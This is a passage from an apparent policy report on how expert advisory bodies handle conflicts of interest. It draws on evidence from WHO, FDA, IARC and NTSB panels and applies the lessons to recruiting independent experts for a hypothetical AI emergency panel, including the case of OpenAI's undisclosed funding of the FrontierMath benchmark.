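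The reviewers also wanted WHO to give states all the documents that the committee receives, through the Event Information Site, WHO's online channel to governments. They suggested an open call for the IHR Expert Roster to bring in younger experts and a better mix of genders, regions and professions. Dolea recorded no specific action on either recommendation. The 2024 amendments partly address the first, because the Director-General must now send states the evidence for temporary recommendations. That could still leave out a document with evidence against them, which might be the most useful one for a government trying to judge the advice.

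An open call would also help with conflicts of interest, although the reviewers proposed it for other reasons. It would enlarge the roster, giving WHO more people to choose from when a well-known specialist has a troublesome tie. But states would still fill many of the places, and expertise on a rare virus requires having worked with it. For some diseases there may be only a handful of suitable people, however widely WHO advertises.

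### What is still closed

WHO does not explain why it chose particular members. The general criteria in the IHR are public, and members' job titles often suggest a reason, but readers can't tell who else WHO considered or why it preferred one virologist to another. WHO could write a sentence about each member's role, such as "expert on smallpox vaccines" or "led the response to an earlier outbreak". This would take very little time and make an odd choice easier to spot.

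Outsiders also get a report of the meeting but no minutes. There are good reasons for keeping the discussion private. But when a committee divides, readers of a report without names can't tell whether the members with industry ties were all on one side. WHO could report whether the members with declared interests disagreed among themselves, without attributing views to anyone.

The least visible interests are those of people who work for governments. An official may have no shares or consultancies and still find it hard to give advice that would embarrass her minister or damage her country's trade. In 2009 Rogelio Pérez Padilla headed a national institute in Mexico, one of the first two countries affected, and WHO's summary recorded no relevant interest for him. Mexico had a great deal to lose from travel restrictions, though there is no sign that his job influenced his advice. Masato Tashiro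 said that a Japanese official could have no interests in private companies, which shows how easily people equate conflicts of interest with company money.

The 2024 mpox committee included Aalisha Sahukhan, from Fiji's health ministry, and Tomoya Saito, from Japan's National Institute of Infectious Diseases. WHO's list shows their employers, but not whether their governments had taken a position on the matters before the committee. It also doesn't show which member, if any, an affected state had nominated. The IHR encourage such nominations because a local expert may know things the other members don't. Marking the nominee on the list would let readers consider both that knowledge and the nominee's possible loyalty to the state.

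## Do disclosure and exclusion protect expert advice?

Most proposals for reforming the Emergency Committee assume that company ties distort experts' advice, and that WHO would get better advice if it published the ties or removed the experts who have them. Researchers have tested these assumptions mainly on panels that judge medicines, which make many recommendations that outsiders can compare. They found that experts with ties to a company are somewhat more likely to favour its product. Disclosing a tie does little to correct this, and excluding the expert can leave a panel with less knowledge.

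### How much do ties change recommendations?

In *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, published in the BMJ, Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020) reviewed 21 studies that compared recommendations about drugs and medical devices from people with and without financial ties to industry. The studies covered clinical guidelines for doctors on how to treat a condition, reports of committees that advise regulators, opinion pieces, and narrative reviews, in which an author surveys the research without a systematic search.

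The table gives relative risks. A relative risk of 1.20 means that a favourable recommendation was 1.2 times as likely when there was a financial tie. The 95 per cent confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes 1, the data are compatible with ties making no difference.

| What the reviewers compared | Data | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
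|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 guidelines | 1.26 | 0.93–1.69 |
| Committee reports | 629 reports | 1.20 | 0.99–1.45 |
| Votes of individual committee members | 17,816 votes | 1.14 | 1.07–1.21 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 pieces | 2.62 | 0.91–7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 reviews | 1.20 | 0.97–1.49 |
| All four kinds of document together | 13 studies | 1.26 | 1.09–1.44 |

The most precise result is for individual votes, and it shows a modest effect. If 60 out of 100 members without ties voted to approve a drug, about 68 out of 100 members with ties would. Four members of the 2009 Emergency Committee had drug-industry ties, so a shift of that size would amount to about a third of one vote. But WHO's expert committees don't vote on scientific questions, and a member who argues well could have a larger effect by persuading the others.

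The estimate for opinion pieces is the highest and the least certain. Nejstgaard and colleagues suggest that people who write opinion pieces have more room for interpretation than those who write guidelines by a standard method. The study of academics in British newspapers during the H1N1 pandemic also found a large difference, perhaps for the same reason. If this is right, ties matter more when a committee has to guess how bad something will become than when it applies fixed criteria, as in the move to Phase 6.

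A serious problem in 15 of the 21 studies is that the recommendations may have differed in more than the experts' ties, for instance because they concerned different cancer drugs. Companies probably hire more experts in fields where new drugs look promising, so experts in those fields could have both more ties and more drugs worth recommending. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low. Only the combined result for all four kinds of document was statistically significant, and the reviewers had not planned that analysis in advance.

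Undisclosed ties could bias the results the other way, making the difference look smaller than it is. Eleven of the studies relied only on what the documents disclosed, so they probably counted some experts with ties as independent.

*How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* treats the influence of ties as uncertain, because the interval for guidelines includes no effect and even an effect in the opposite direction. That is a fair reading of the guideline data, but the result for individual votes is harder to dismiss because members with and without ties often judge the same drug at the same meeting.

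### Ties to one company or to several

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether to approve a new drug. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 of these votes, from 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It separated members with financial interests only in the sponsor, the company whose product was under review, from those who also had interests in its competitors.

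Compared with members who had no ties, members tied only to the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in the sponsor's favor. The odds were almost five times as high for those who served on advisory boards only for the sponsor. Members tied to both the sponsor and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

If members without ties voted for the sponsor half the time, then on these figures members with ties only to the sponsor would do so about 60 per cent of the time. The rate would be about 83 per cent for members who sat only on the sponsor's advisory boards and about 54 per cent for members with ties on both sides.

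An expert's ties to a drug's sponsor and to its competitor may roughly cancel out, because the competitor often loses when the drug is approved. This is less reassuring in a pandemic, when rival firms can gain from the same decision. Arnold Monto had declared consultancies for five companies in 2009, and several of them stood to gain together if governments bought vaccine.

Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that committee members with conflicts of interest were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but less likely to under a broader one. Members' expertise predicted their votes better than their conflicts did.

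*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, in which Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand reviewed 18 studies, also found mixed evidence on whether financial conflicts were linked to members' votes. The evidence was much more consistent for members of the public who speak at these meetings. Speakers with financial conflicts had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of supporting the product under review.

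Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, studied 1,481 of these testimonies. PharmaVoice, a trade publication, reported that 43 per cent came from speakers who disclosed a conflict, often because a company had paid for their travel and lodging. These speakers were 11 per cent more likely to support the drug, according to Mass General Brigham. That figure and odds three times as high can describe the same gap. For example, if 86 per cent of speakers without conflicts and 95 per cent of those with conflicts supported a drug, the second group would be about 10 per cent more likely to support it, with odds about three times as high.

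### Why tied experts might give different advice

Gratitude is the most familiar explanation. A scientist who receives fees from a company may come to think well of it without noticing. Dependence is a stronger influence, because a laboratory may have to dismiss staff if a company withdraws its money. Dependence can also affect organisations that claim to speak for the public. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) cites an estimate that 12 per cent of patient advocacy groups that take industry money get more than half their funding from it.

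Experts can also share a company's outlook without having financial ties to it. They may have trained with its scientists, worked on the same data and learned to see the same problem as urgent. Nejstgaard and colleagues found one relevant study, of 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening. Panels that included a radiologist were 2.1 times as likely to recommend routine screening, but the confidence interval ran from 0.92 to 4.77. Radiologists also earn money from screening, so the study doesn't fully separate the effect of outlook from that of income.

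Careers have a similar effect. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, an article on how doctors write treatment guidelines, cites a report that researchers who have staked their careers on a theory are likely to resist the conclusion that their whole field has found nothing. Filling in a declaration form could not remove this problem, and a panel of only people with nothing at stake might know very little.

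Companies may also choose experts who already agree with them. The same article quotes a pharmaceutical marketing textbook that advises companies to identify influential people who can, among other things, "help draft treatment guidelines". A company would prefer a scientist who already admires its drug, so her financial tie and favourable vote would occur together even if the money had not influenced her vote. The public speakers at FDA meetings are probably an example. Among patients and relatives with personal experience of the drug, 99 per cent supported approval, and many of those patients had taken it in trials.

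If experts with company ties favour companies mainly because companies choose people who already agree with them, critics are wrong to describe these experts as bought. The convening body still has a problem, because a panel full of such experts will contain too many enthusiasts. It could deal with this by looking for sceptics, which is a different task from checking declaration forms.

### When disclosure makes advisers more biased

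Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested the effect of disclosing a conflict of interest. Volunteers estimated the value of a jar of coins and earned more for an accurate answer. Each received advice from another volunteer who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was high, and the experimenters disclosed this conflict of interest to only some of the estimators.

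Advisers with a conflict of interest gave inflated figures, and disclosure led them to inflate the figures further. The estimators did not discount the advice enough, even when they knew about the conflict. One likely reason is that hearing a number shifts a person's own estimate towards it.

Cain and colleagues gave two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who has disclosed a conflict of interest may feel morally licensed to pursue his own interest, since the other person has been warned. He may also exaggerate because he expects the other person to discount his advice.

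In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) reported a similar experiment with house prices and much the same result. Sunita Sah repeated the experiment in a study published in 2019 and again found that disclosure made advisers more biased. Neither study provided much evidence that disclosure changed what the recipients did, for example by making their estimates less accurate. The effect on advisers is therefore better established than any harm to the people they advise.

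In some other experiments, advisers gave less biased advice when the recipients knew about the conflict. In one test of financial advice, disclosure left the adviser worse off and did not hurt the client. Cain and Banker argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (2020) that such favourable results often come from artificial experiments, which make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain has a stake in the original finding, but this is a good point about expert panels. A virologist who overrates a vaccine usually believes what she says, so her listeners have no lie to detect.

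More general evidence suggests that moral licensing, the tendency to behave worse after behaving well, is stronger when other people are watching. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025) combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. The effect was 0.65 standard deviations when participants were observed and 0.13 when they were not. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results lowered these estimates to 0.51 and about zero.

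Licensing could well occur on an advisory panel, since an expert declares her ties to a room of colleagues. But her colleagues, unlike the volunteers who guessed the value of a jar of coins, know the subject and can challenge her. WHO's practice of telling the other members about declared interests may therefore be more useful than the coin experiment suggests, provided members feel free to object.

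Disclosure can also affect which ties people accept. In US states whose laws required public disclosure of companies' payments to doctors, payments fell among doctors who accepted less than $100 but rose among those who accepted more. Publicity may deter people from accepting a free meal more than from accepting a valuable consultancy.

According to the 2011 study, disclosure could still do more good than harm, as long as readers could understand it and nobody treated it as a substitute for removing the conflict. Disclosure is useful to a convening body mainly for deciding whom to exclude, which WHO cannot do without knowing about experts' ties.

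An organisation that asks experts to disclose their conflicts of interest often won't learn about all of them. *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines* examined 45 guidelines, many of them from Danish medical societies. Of the 254 guideline authors, 135 had conflicts of interest, but only one guideline disclosed any, and it did so for three authors. Ties through other organisations are especially easy to miss. On the FDA's form for committee members, a patient representative might report that a drug company funds her charity under "Other Involvements", a section that takes up about 2 per cent of the form, according to Kanter and Mankowitz.

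### Should panels exclude every tied expert?

Barbara Mintzes, who researches drug promotion, took the strictest position in the 2010 debate about WHO. She wanted to keep everyone with relevant ties to a company off committees that write guidelines. Karl Nicholson, who wrote an annex to WHO's 2004 guidance, replied to this kind of argument that companies and people with conflicts of interest hold some of the most relevant knowledge, and that excluding them from discussions could deprive WHO of important new information.

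Harvey Fineberg, who was then leading the review of WHO's pandemic response, thought disclosing interests was sometimes enough, as in a scientific journal. For experts whose judgement influences policy, he said, "revealing is not enough". A government that receives an emergency recommendation has little time to look up other sources and make up its own mind, as a journal's readers can.

Mintzes and Nicholson disagreed less than it first appears. Nicholson worried about losing the knowledge of experts with industry ties. Mintzes wanted to keep those experts from making the decision, but she was happy for committees to consult them separately, behind what she called a "firewall". One of the researchers who studied public speakers at FDA meetings took a similar view, telling the Harvard Gazette (2025) that experts often work with companies on new drugs and "you still want to hear their expertise".

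Excluding experts with conflicts of interest can make a committee less expert, at least in some fields. In 2007 the US Congress limited how many members with financial conflicts could sit on FDA committees, hoping to reduce the influence of drug companies. Cooper and Golec found that the members' average expertise then dropped sharply and that votes for approval became more common. Less specialised members may have found it harder to spot the weaknesses in a company's trial. But the FDA may also have been reviewing better drugs by then, and a vote for approval isn't necessarily a mistake.

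Nejstgaard and colleagues offer some evidence in favour of the stricter rules. The one study in their analysis that covered only FDA committees from 2008 onwards found a weaker link between ties and favourable votes than the earlier studies did, possibly because the FDA was by then keeping out the people with the most worrying conflicts. Congress removed the limit in 2012.

Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committees Free Of Conflicts May Be Unfeasible, FDA Review Says* reports that an independent review for the FDA found that committees without any conflicts would be expensive and slow to assemble, and perhaps impossible for certain topics. Organisations often fail to meet even less strict standards that they set themselves. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* examined 41 organisations that said most members of a guideline committee must be free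 of conflicts, and found that 25 of them had produced a guideline for which most committee members disclosed ties to companies.

A panel is probably better off with a weaker rule it can keep than a stricter one it will break under pressure. Three public bodies have tried the compromise between Mintzes's and Nicholson's positions, each setting different limits on what an expert with a conflict of interest may do.

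### Invited specialists at the cancer agency

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), WHO's cancer agency, convenes working groups to judge whether substances and other exposures cause cancer. If someone has essential knowledge but also a conflict of interest that rules out membership, IARC can bring that person in as an "invited specialist". The preamble that governs these evaluations allows invited specialists to contribute to the discussion, but not to draft text that describes or interprets the cancer data or to take part in the evaluation. IARC invites them only when it needs them, and in small numbers.

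IARC also publishes the names of participants about two months before a meeting and tells outsiders not to lobby them. It does this even when an industry has a lot of money at stake, which weakens WHO's 2009 claim that experts needed anonymity. But IARC plans its meetings long in advance, while an Emergency Committee may have two days' notice.

The arrangement drew criticism after a working group of 17 experts classified glyphosate, a widely used weedkiller, as probably carcinogenic to humans in March 2015. The invited specialist was Christopher Portier, a retired US government scientist who worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group. He later became a paid expert for lawyers suing Monsanto, which made glyphosate products, and the company's defenders accused him of influencing the classification.

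IARC's rules barred Portier from drafting and voting, so he had no part in the classification, and the 17 members were free to ignore him. But he was present while they discussed the evidence and could still have influenced them. WHO's advisers could influence an Emergency Committee in the same way. IARC could reduce this risk by having specialists answer questions and then leave, although the members could not check technical points with them later.

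### Waivers at the US drug regulator

The FDA gives experts with financial ties more power than IARC does. Federal law generally bars committee members from meetings that could affect their own financial interests or those of a spouse or child. The FDA can grant a waiver if the need for the expert outweighs the potential conflict, or if the interest is too small to be likely to affect the expert's work. A member with a waiver can join the committee's discussion and usually its vote. The FDA makes the final decision and can reject the committee's advice.

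The FDA must publish the type and size of the interest, and its reasons for the waiver, at least 15 days before the meeting. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes a case from January 2025 in which a member of a committee reviewing an injection for leg pain owned shares worth between $25,000 and $50,000 in two competing firms. The FDA decided that it needed the member's expertise and that the interest, which was less than 5 per cent of the member's investments outside property, was not substantial.

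Waivers are now fairly rare. The two committees that review opioid painkillers met 17 times between June 2018 and May 2025, and the FDA issued 496 invitations to members. Those invitations led to 15 recusals for conflicts and one waiver. Both were more common on the cancer drug committee, which had 57 recusals and 24 waivers from 673 invitations between June 2018 and late 2024.

These figures suggest that the FDA can usually fill a committee without waivers, though some subjects are harder than others. They do not show that the members were free of ties. The FDA may avoid inviting people whose conflicts it already knows about, and its legal definition of a conflict leaves out many relationships that would worry an outsider.

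The FDA handles some of those relationships through a separate permission, called an appearance authorisation, for members who have no disqualifying financial interest but whose impartiality a reasonable person might doubt. It granted 123 between fiscal years 2018 and 2024 but doesn't publish them, saying that federal ethics rules generally prevent it. Kanter and Mankowitz studied patient and consumer representatives at 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38 per cent of the meetings, at least one representative was active in an advocacy group that drug companies funded. At 11 per cent, the funders included the sponsor of the drug under review.

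GAO found that the FDA relies on members to report their own interests and doesn't check other sources, which its officials consider unreliable or not directly relevant. The FDA also no longer explains how it decides what counts as a financial conflict. It withdrew its published ten-step procedure in 2019 to update it and had not replaced it by March 2026. The public can read the reasons for each waiver but not the standard for deciding who needs one. The US health department agreed to fix this.

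A more basic weakness is that careful rules for a committee give little protection if the official it advises can replace it with a more convenient group. The FDA can often seek advice elsewhere. In 2025 its commissioner, Martin Makary, began convening "expert panels", and the agency held five such meetings that year. FDA officials say the law on advisory committees doesn't apply to these panels. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer publication, objected that FDA leaders had handpicked the members with too little attention to conflicts of interest. FDA leaders also said they wanted to "get away" from asking outside experts to vote on individual drugs, according to the American Action Forum, a US policy institute.

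### Manufacturers in accident investigations

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates accidents with help from companies that may be to blame. After an air crash, it can make the airline, the aircraft manufacturer and the engine maker "parties" to the investigation if they can supply useful technical staff. These staff join groups that examine the wreckage, the engines or the maintenance records, and an NTSB investigator leads each group. The rules bar lawyers and insurers from representing a party.

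Parties help establish the facts. A manufacturer's engineers can explain how a valve works, for example. Parties can also submit proposed findings, but they do not help write the NTSB's analysis. NTSB staff draft the report, and the Board, which has five members when full, votes on the probable cause.

The Board has reached conclusions that a manufacturer opposed. In September 1994, a Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh, killing all 132 people on board. Boeing was a party to the investigation, and investigators needed its knowledge of the rudder. The company argued that the pilots' actions were the more likely cause, but in 1999 the Board concluded that a jammed valve had most likely made the rudder move in the opposite direction to the one the pilots commanded.

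The arrangement is weaker when a company leaves something out. After TWA Flight 800 exploded off New York in July 1996, investigators focused on vapour in the fuel tank of the Boeing 747. Boeing, a party to the investigation, had studied overheating near the tanks of a military version of the aircraft in 1980, but the investigators did not receive the study until 1999. The delay may have been innocent, since the work came from the company's military side, but it left investigators without a relevant document for almost three years.

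The RAND Corporation, a research institute that reviewed the system at the Board's request, warned in 2000 that parties facing lawsuits had a strong interest in an investigation's outcome. It recommended that the Board make more use of outside experts who were not parties. The Board can punish companies that break its rules. In 2018 it removed Tesla from a crash investigation for releasing information early. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation into a panel blowout on an Alaska Airlines aircraft, because Boeing had given unpublished details to reporters. However, leaks to the press are much easier to detect than withheld documents.

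Unlike a WHO committee, the NTSB can subpoena records, and it has its own investigators and laboratories to test much of what the parties say. A body without these tools could still ask manufacturers for facts and give the companies no part in its conclusions, but it would have to accept many of those facts without checking them.

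## How much frontier AI expertise is independent of the developers?

An AI emergency panel is a hypothetical international body of experts that would advise on whether an AI event was an emergency. Finding members would be hard because the panel would have to judge the products of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and much of the knowledge it needed would be inside those companies.

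WHO had a milder version of this problem in 2009. Most of the Emergency Committee's influenza specialists had ties to drug companies, but they worked for public laboratories or universities, and no company controlled access to the virus. An AI developer, by contrast, can decide who studies a model it hasn't released.

### Where the models, researchers and computers are

Companies build nearly all the leading models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, uses a list of notable models compiled by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Of the 95 models listed for 2025, companies produced 87, universities produced one, and companies and universities jointly produced five. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The United States accounted for 50 models and China for 30, so a panel that wanted members from many countries would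 find few people outside those two who had built one. Epoch picks the models by hand, and some are notable without being especially capable, so companies probably account for an even larger share of frontier models.

Universities still produce most AI research, with 68 per cent of publications in 2024 against 11 per cent for industry. Industry's contribution to each year's 100 most-cited papers fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Academics may therefore know more than the count of models suggests. But companies may be publishing less of what they learn. In 2025, 80 of the 95 notable models were released without their training code. Fudan University notes in a commentary on the same report that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40.

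A growing share of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada is staying in academia. Stanford HAI reports that 65 per cent went into industry in 2024, down from 77 per cent in 2022. The number joining companies barely changed, from 280 to 288, while the number staying in academia rose from 79 to 145. Industry's share had risen over the previous decade. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) puts it at 41 per cent in 2011 and 71 per cent in 2022, slightly below Stanford's figure for 2022. The recent figures are good evidence against a continuing exodus of graduates, but they don't cover senior researchers who have already left. Only nine of the 442 graduates counted for 2024 joined a government, which is a problem for a panel that hopes to recruit from government institutes.

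Most academics also lack the equipment to work on the largest models. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

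Those five companies rent some of their AI computing power to other businesses instead of using it all to train frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most of the world's AI computing power probably goes to users other than the top developers, though the developers' share may grow quickly. For a panel, a tie to a cloud company can therefore also be a tie to a developer. Google, for example, trains its own models and rents computers to others.

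Researchers can do influential work with few GPUs. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found only a modest correlation between the number of GPUs an institution had and how often others cited its papers, though the link with total computing speed was stronger. But citations are a poor measure of the expertise a panel needs, because some members should have seen how the largest models behave during training, which researchers can't do with only a few GPUs.

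Some of this knowledge is also hard to write down. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) found that industry co-authors appeared to contribute something beyond money and hardware, plausibly engineering know-how that people take with them when they change jobs. Former employees could bring that know-how to a panel, but it may go out of date quickly, and they may share their old colleagues' assumptions. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes high turnover among the technical leaders of frontier developers, and a "deeply insular" field whose members come from much the same intellectual tradition.

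### What a panel would need to know

Suppose a developer reported that one of its unreleased models could take over a power grid's control systems. The panel would need to know how such models work in general, what this model can do, and how much harm a grid failure would cause.

University researchers could do a lot to help the panel understand how such models work. Many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and study the models. In 2025 this was the second most common way to release a notable model, after access through the developer's own servers. An academic who has spent years studying these models could probably tell the panel whether the developer's claim was plausible.

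People outside AI companies hold most of the knowledge of the harm. Grid engineers know which equipment would fail first, and hospital managers know how long their generators last. Most have no particular reason to have ties to an AI developer, but they may have other interests. A grid operator, for example, might play down a weakness it should have fixed years ago.

Outsiders find it much harder to learn what the particular model can do. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have technical staff, as do evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. But they can normally test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. Even a public release may not give outsiders access to all of a model's abilities. In September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets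 cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, and that it would at first limit the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers.

Intelligence agencies may know more than the civilian institutes. The journalist VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the US National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. In his judgement, it is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to probe the top models for dangers. If he is right, the best-informed experts outside the companies work for the NSA and would find it very hard to speak freely to an international panel.

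Rival developers also have the skills to test a developer's models. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported that the two companies ran safety tests on each other's models in the summer of 2025. But they tested only publicly available models, and a competitor has a stake in the results.

Leaving company staff off the panel could also change its opinions. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with people in companies and universities about AI that could do AI research by itself. All the participants from frontier companies took the possibility seriously and said their colleagues discussed it regularly, while academics tended to be more sceptical. Company staff said they had watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Sceptics said that companies have reason to exaggerate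 because they need to please investors.

Both groups have a point. The company staff had seen evidence that the academics had not, but some participants said that "deep believers" were the ones who left universities for these companies. A panel of only academics would be more independent but probably slower to believe that a new danger was real.

### Kinds of tie

Ties to drug companies in 2009 were mostly consultancies and research funding. AI researchers can have these ties and some less familiar ones, which they don't always see as conflicts of interest. According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), most scientists know they should report payments and shares, but they vary in whether they declare past funding, special access to data or collaboration with a company.

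A checklist completed for *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) provides a good list of such ties. It asks about research funding, free computing power or model access, current and former jobs, shares, and relatives who work for a company with an interest in language models. Authors must report these ties whether or not they think they affected the work. This team had no support from AI companies and paid about $70 from a public grant to use the models. Independent research can evidently be cheap when it only requires questioning a model that is already on sale.

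The table adds some ties that the checklist leaves out. It shows which way each tie might push an expert, based on who would gain or lose. It does not include measured effects like those for drug panels.

| Tie | Possible push against declaring an emergency | Possible push towards declaring one |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | The employer could lose sales or face new restrictions | The event may involve a rival's model |
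| Shares and options | The price could fall | The expert may own shares in a rival or a security firm |
| Research grants | A critic may not get another grant | Funders may pay more for work on dangers |
| Free computing credits | The company could stop them | Slight, unless a rival supplies them |
| Early access to models | The developer could withdraw it | Worried governments may pay for more testing |
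| Confidentiality terms | The expert can't reveal signs of danger | The expert can't reveal signs that a danger is exaggerated |
| Non-disparagement terms, a promise not to criticise a company | A former employee can't speak against the developer | She may still be free to criticise its rivals |
| Prospective job | The expert may not want to offend a future employer | The job may be with a rival or a new regulator |
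| Donations to a safety group from a developer's shareholders | The group may go easy on that developer | The group may raise more money after a declaration |

Free credits and access are probably the most common of the newer ties. Anthropic and OpenAI run access programmes for outside researchers, and Stanford HAI offers grants of Google cloud credits, according to references in *After the Award* (2026). This tie doesn't make the figures in Stanford HAI's AI Index less useful, but a rule excluding everyone whose institution accepted such credits would rule out many people.

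Researchers disagree about whether this help is good for universities. It lets academics do work they could not otherwise afford, but critics of free computing power argue that it makes them dependent. These critics cite Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, who warned in 2023 that industry was coming to dominate AI research. In 2021, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that industry's dominance has already affected what safety researchers choose to study. If so, a panel could find plenty of experts on the dangers that companies like to fund research on, but few on other dangers.

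Unlike the other ties, confidentiality and non-disparagement terms can stop an honest expert from giving her view at all. A former employee may know that a developer ignored a warning and want to tell the panel, but these terms could prevent her. If she declared her old job, the panel would learn that she had a tie, but not what she was holding back.

Declaration forms may also miss many ties in this field. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that one in five prominent papers about social media indicated any tie to industry. When the study also counted the ties of reviewers and editors, only about one in five papers was likely to have been independent of industry throughout. The study covers social media rather than frontier AI, though some companies, such as Meta, work in both. A panel that relied on published statements could easily overestimate the independence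 of AI researchers in the same way.

### Pressure in both directions

Critics in 2009 suspected WHO's experts of being too ready to declare a pandemic. With AI, the developer whose model caused the trouble would usually prefer no declaration, because customers might leave and governments might restrict the model or others like it.

If governments restricted only one developer's model, its competitors could gain. The ties of an expert linked to several developers might then roughly offset each other, as seems to have happened on US drug committees. But if a declaration led governments to restrict every frontier model, all the developers would lose, and the expert's ties would all create a bias in the same direction. The panel would need to know which measures were likely before it could tell how a tie would bias an expert.

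Safety groups also have something at stake. A group that has warned about AI for years would look prescient if the panel declared an emergency, and donors might give it more money. Its staff may be right about the danger, but the head of a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development could have a conflict of interest under WHO's standard for people who lead organisations with a fixed public position.

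A developer's interest isn't always clear. A company that announces its model is dangerously good at hacking invites regulation, but it also tells customers and investors how capable the model is. A panel therefore couldn't correct for company ties by assuming that people with those ties always understate the danger.

### Shares with a public price

Anthropic, a leading frontier developer, sold shares to the public in November 2026. Two months earlier, Axios had described how Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to convince Wall Street that their businesses were sound and governments that their models did not pose unacceptable risks. An emergency declaration could undermine both efforts at once.

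The flotation gave Anthropic's shares a market price that could react to a panel's decision within minutes. Members would often know the likely decision before the public, and they could profit from a fall in the price as well as a rise. Trading on inside information would be a much more practical worry for an AI panel than it was for most of WHO's committees, and members who traded innocently could still come under suspicion.

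Many more people can now own a small part of Anthropic, some without knowing it, because a pension or investment fund bought the shares for them. Excluding everyone with any holding would make little sense. A panel could instead disregard small holdings, as the US Food and Drug Administration sometimes does, because shares that have a public price are easy to value.

Financial ties to a developer are also easier to end when its shares trade publicly. A former employee may find it hard to sell shares in a private company, but can usually sell shares in a public one once any restrictions have expired. After selling, she would no longer lose money if the panel declared an emergency, though she would still have her old friendships and habits of thought, and perhaps a confidentiality agreement.

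### FrontierMath and the undisclosed funder

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored just over 25 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. According to Fortune (2025), earlier models had scored less than 2 per cent. Epoch AI had created the test, so it appeared to be independent of OpenAI.

OpenAI had paid for the test, and its contract had stopped Epoch from saying so until the day OpenAI announced o3. The connection became widely known only after one of Epoch's contractors wrote about it in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that, according to the post, they had not known about OpenAI's role. They had signed agreements to keep the problems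 secret, and most believed only Epoch would use the problems.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 questions and owns them. OpenAI could see the questions and solutions, except for 50 that Epoch held back. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and admitted mistakes. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

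None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. Epoch could check for that with the 50 withheld questions, because a model that had only memorised the others would do much worse on them. But people who read about o3's score in December 2024 didn't know about OpenAI's access, so they couldn't take it into account.

The mathematicians' position is the most worrying part for an emergency panel. If a panel had asked one of them to declare any ties to OpenAI, she could honestly have written "none". WHO failed to publish experts' drug-company payments with its 2004 guidance, but those experts at least knew about the payments. A declaration form can't reveal a tie that the expert doesn't know about, so a panel would also have to ask the organisations she works for.

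Epoch had approached several other funders before it made the agreement with OpenAI. Good tests are expensive, and the companies that most want them have the most money. Epoch has since found other support. Epoch AI's *Our Funding* lists every donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Publishing the list is a clear improvement, but to trace money from developers' shareholders, a reader would also need to know what the people behind each foundation own.

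### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

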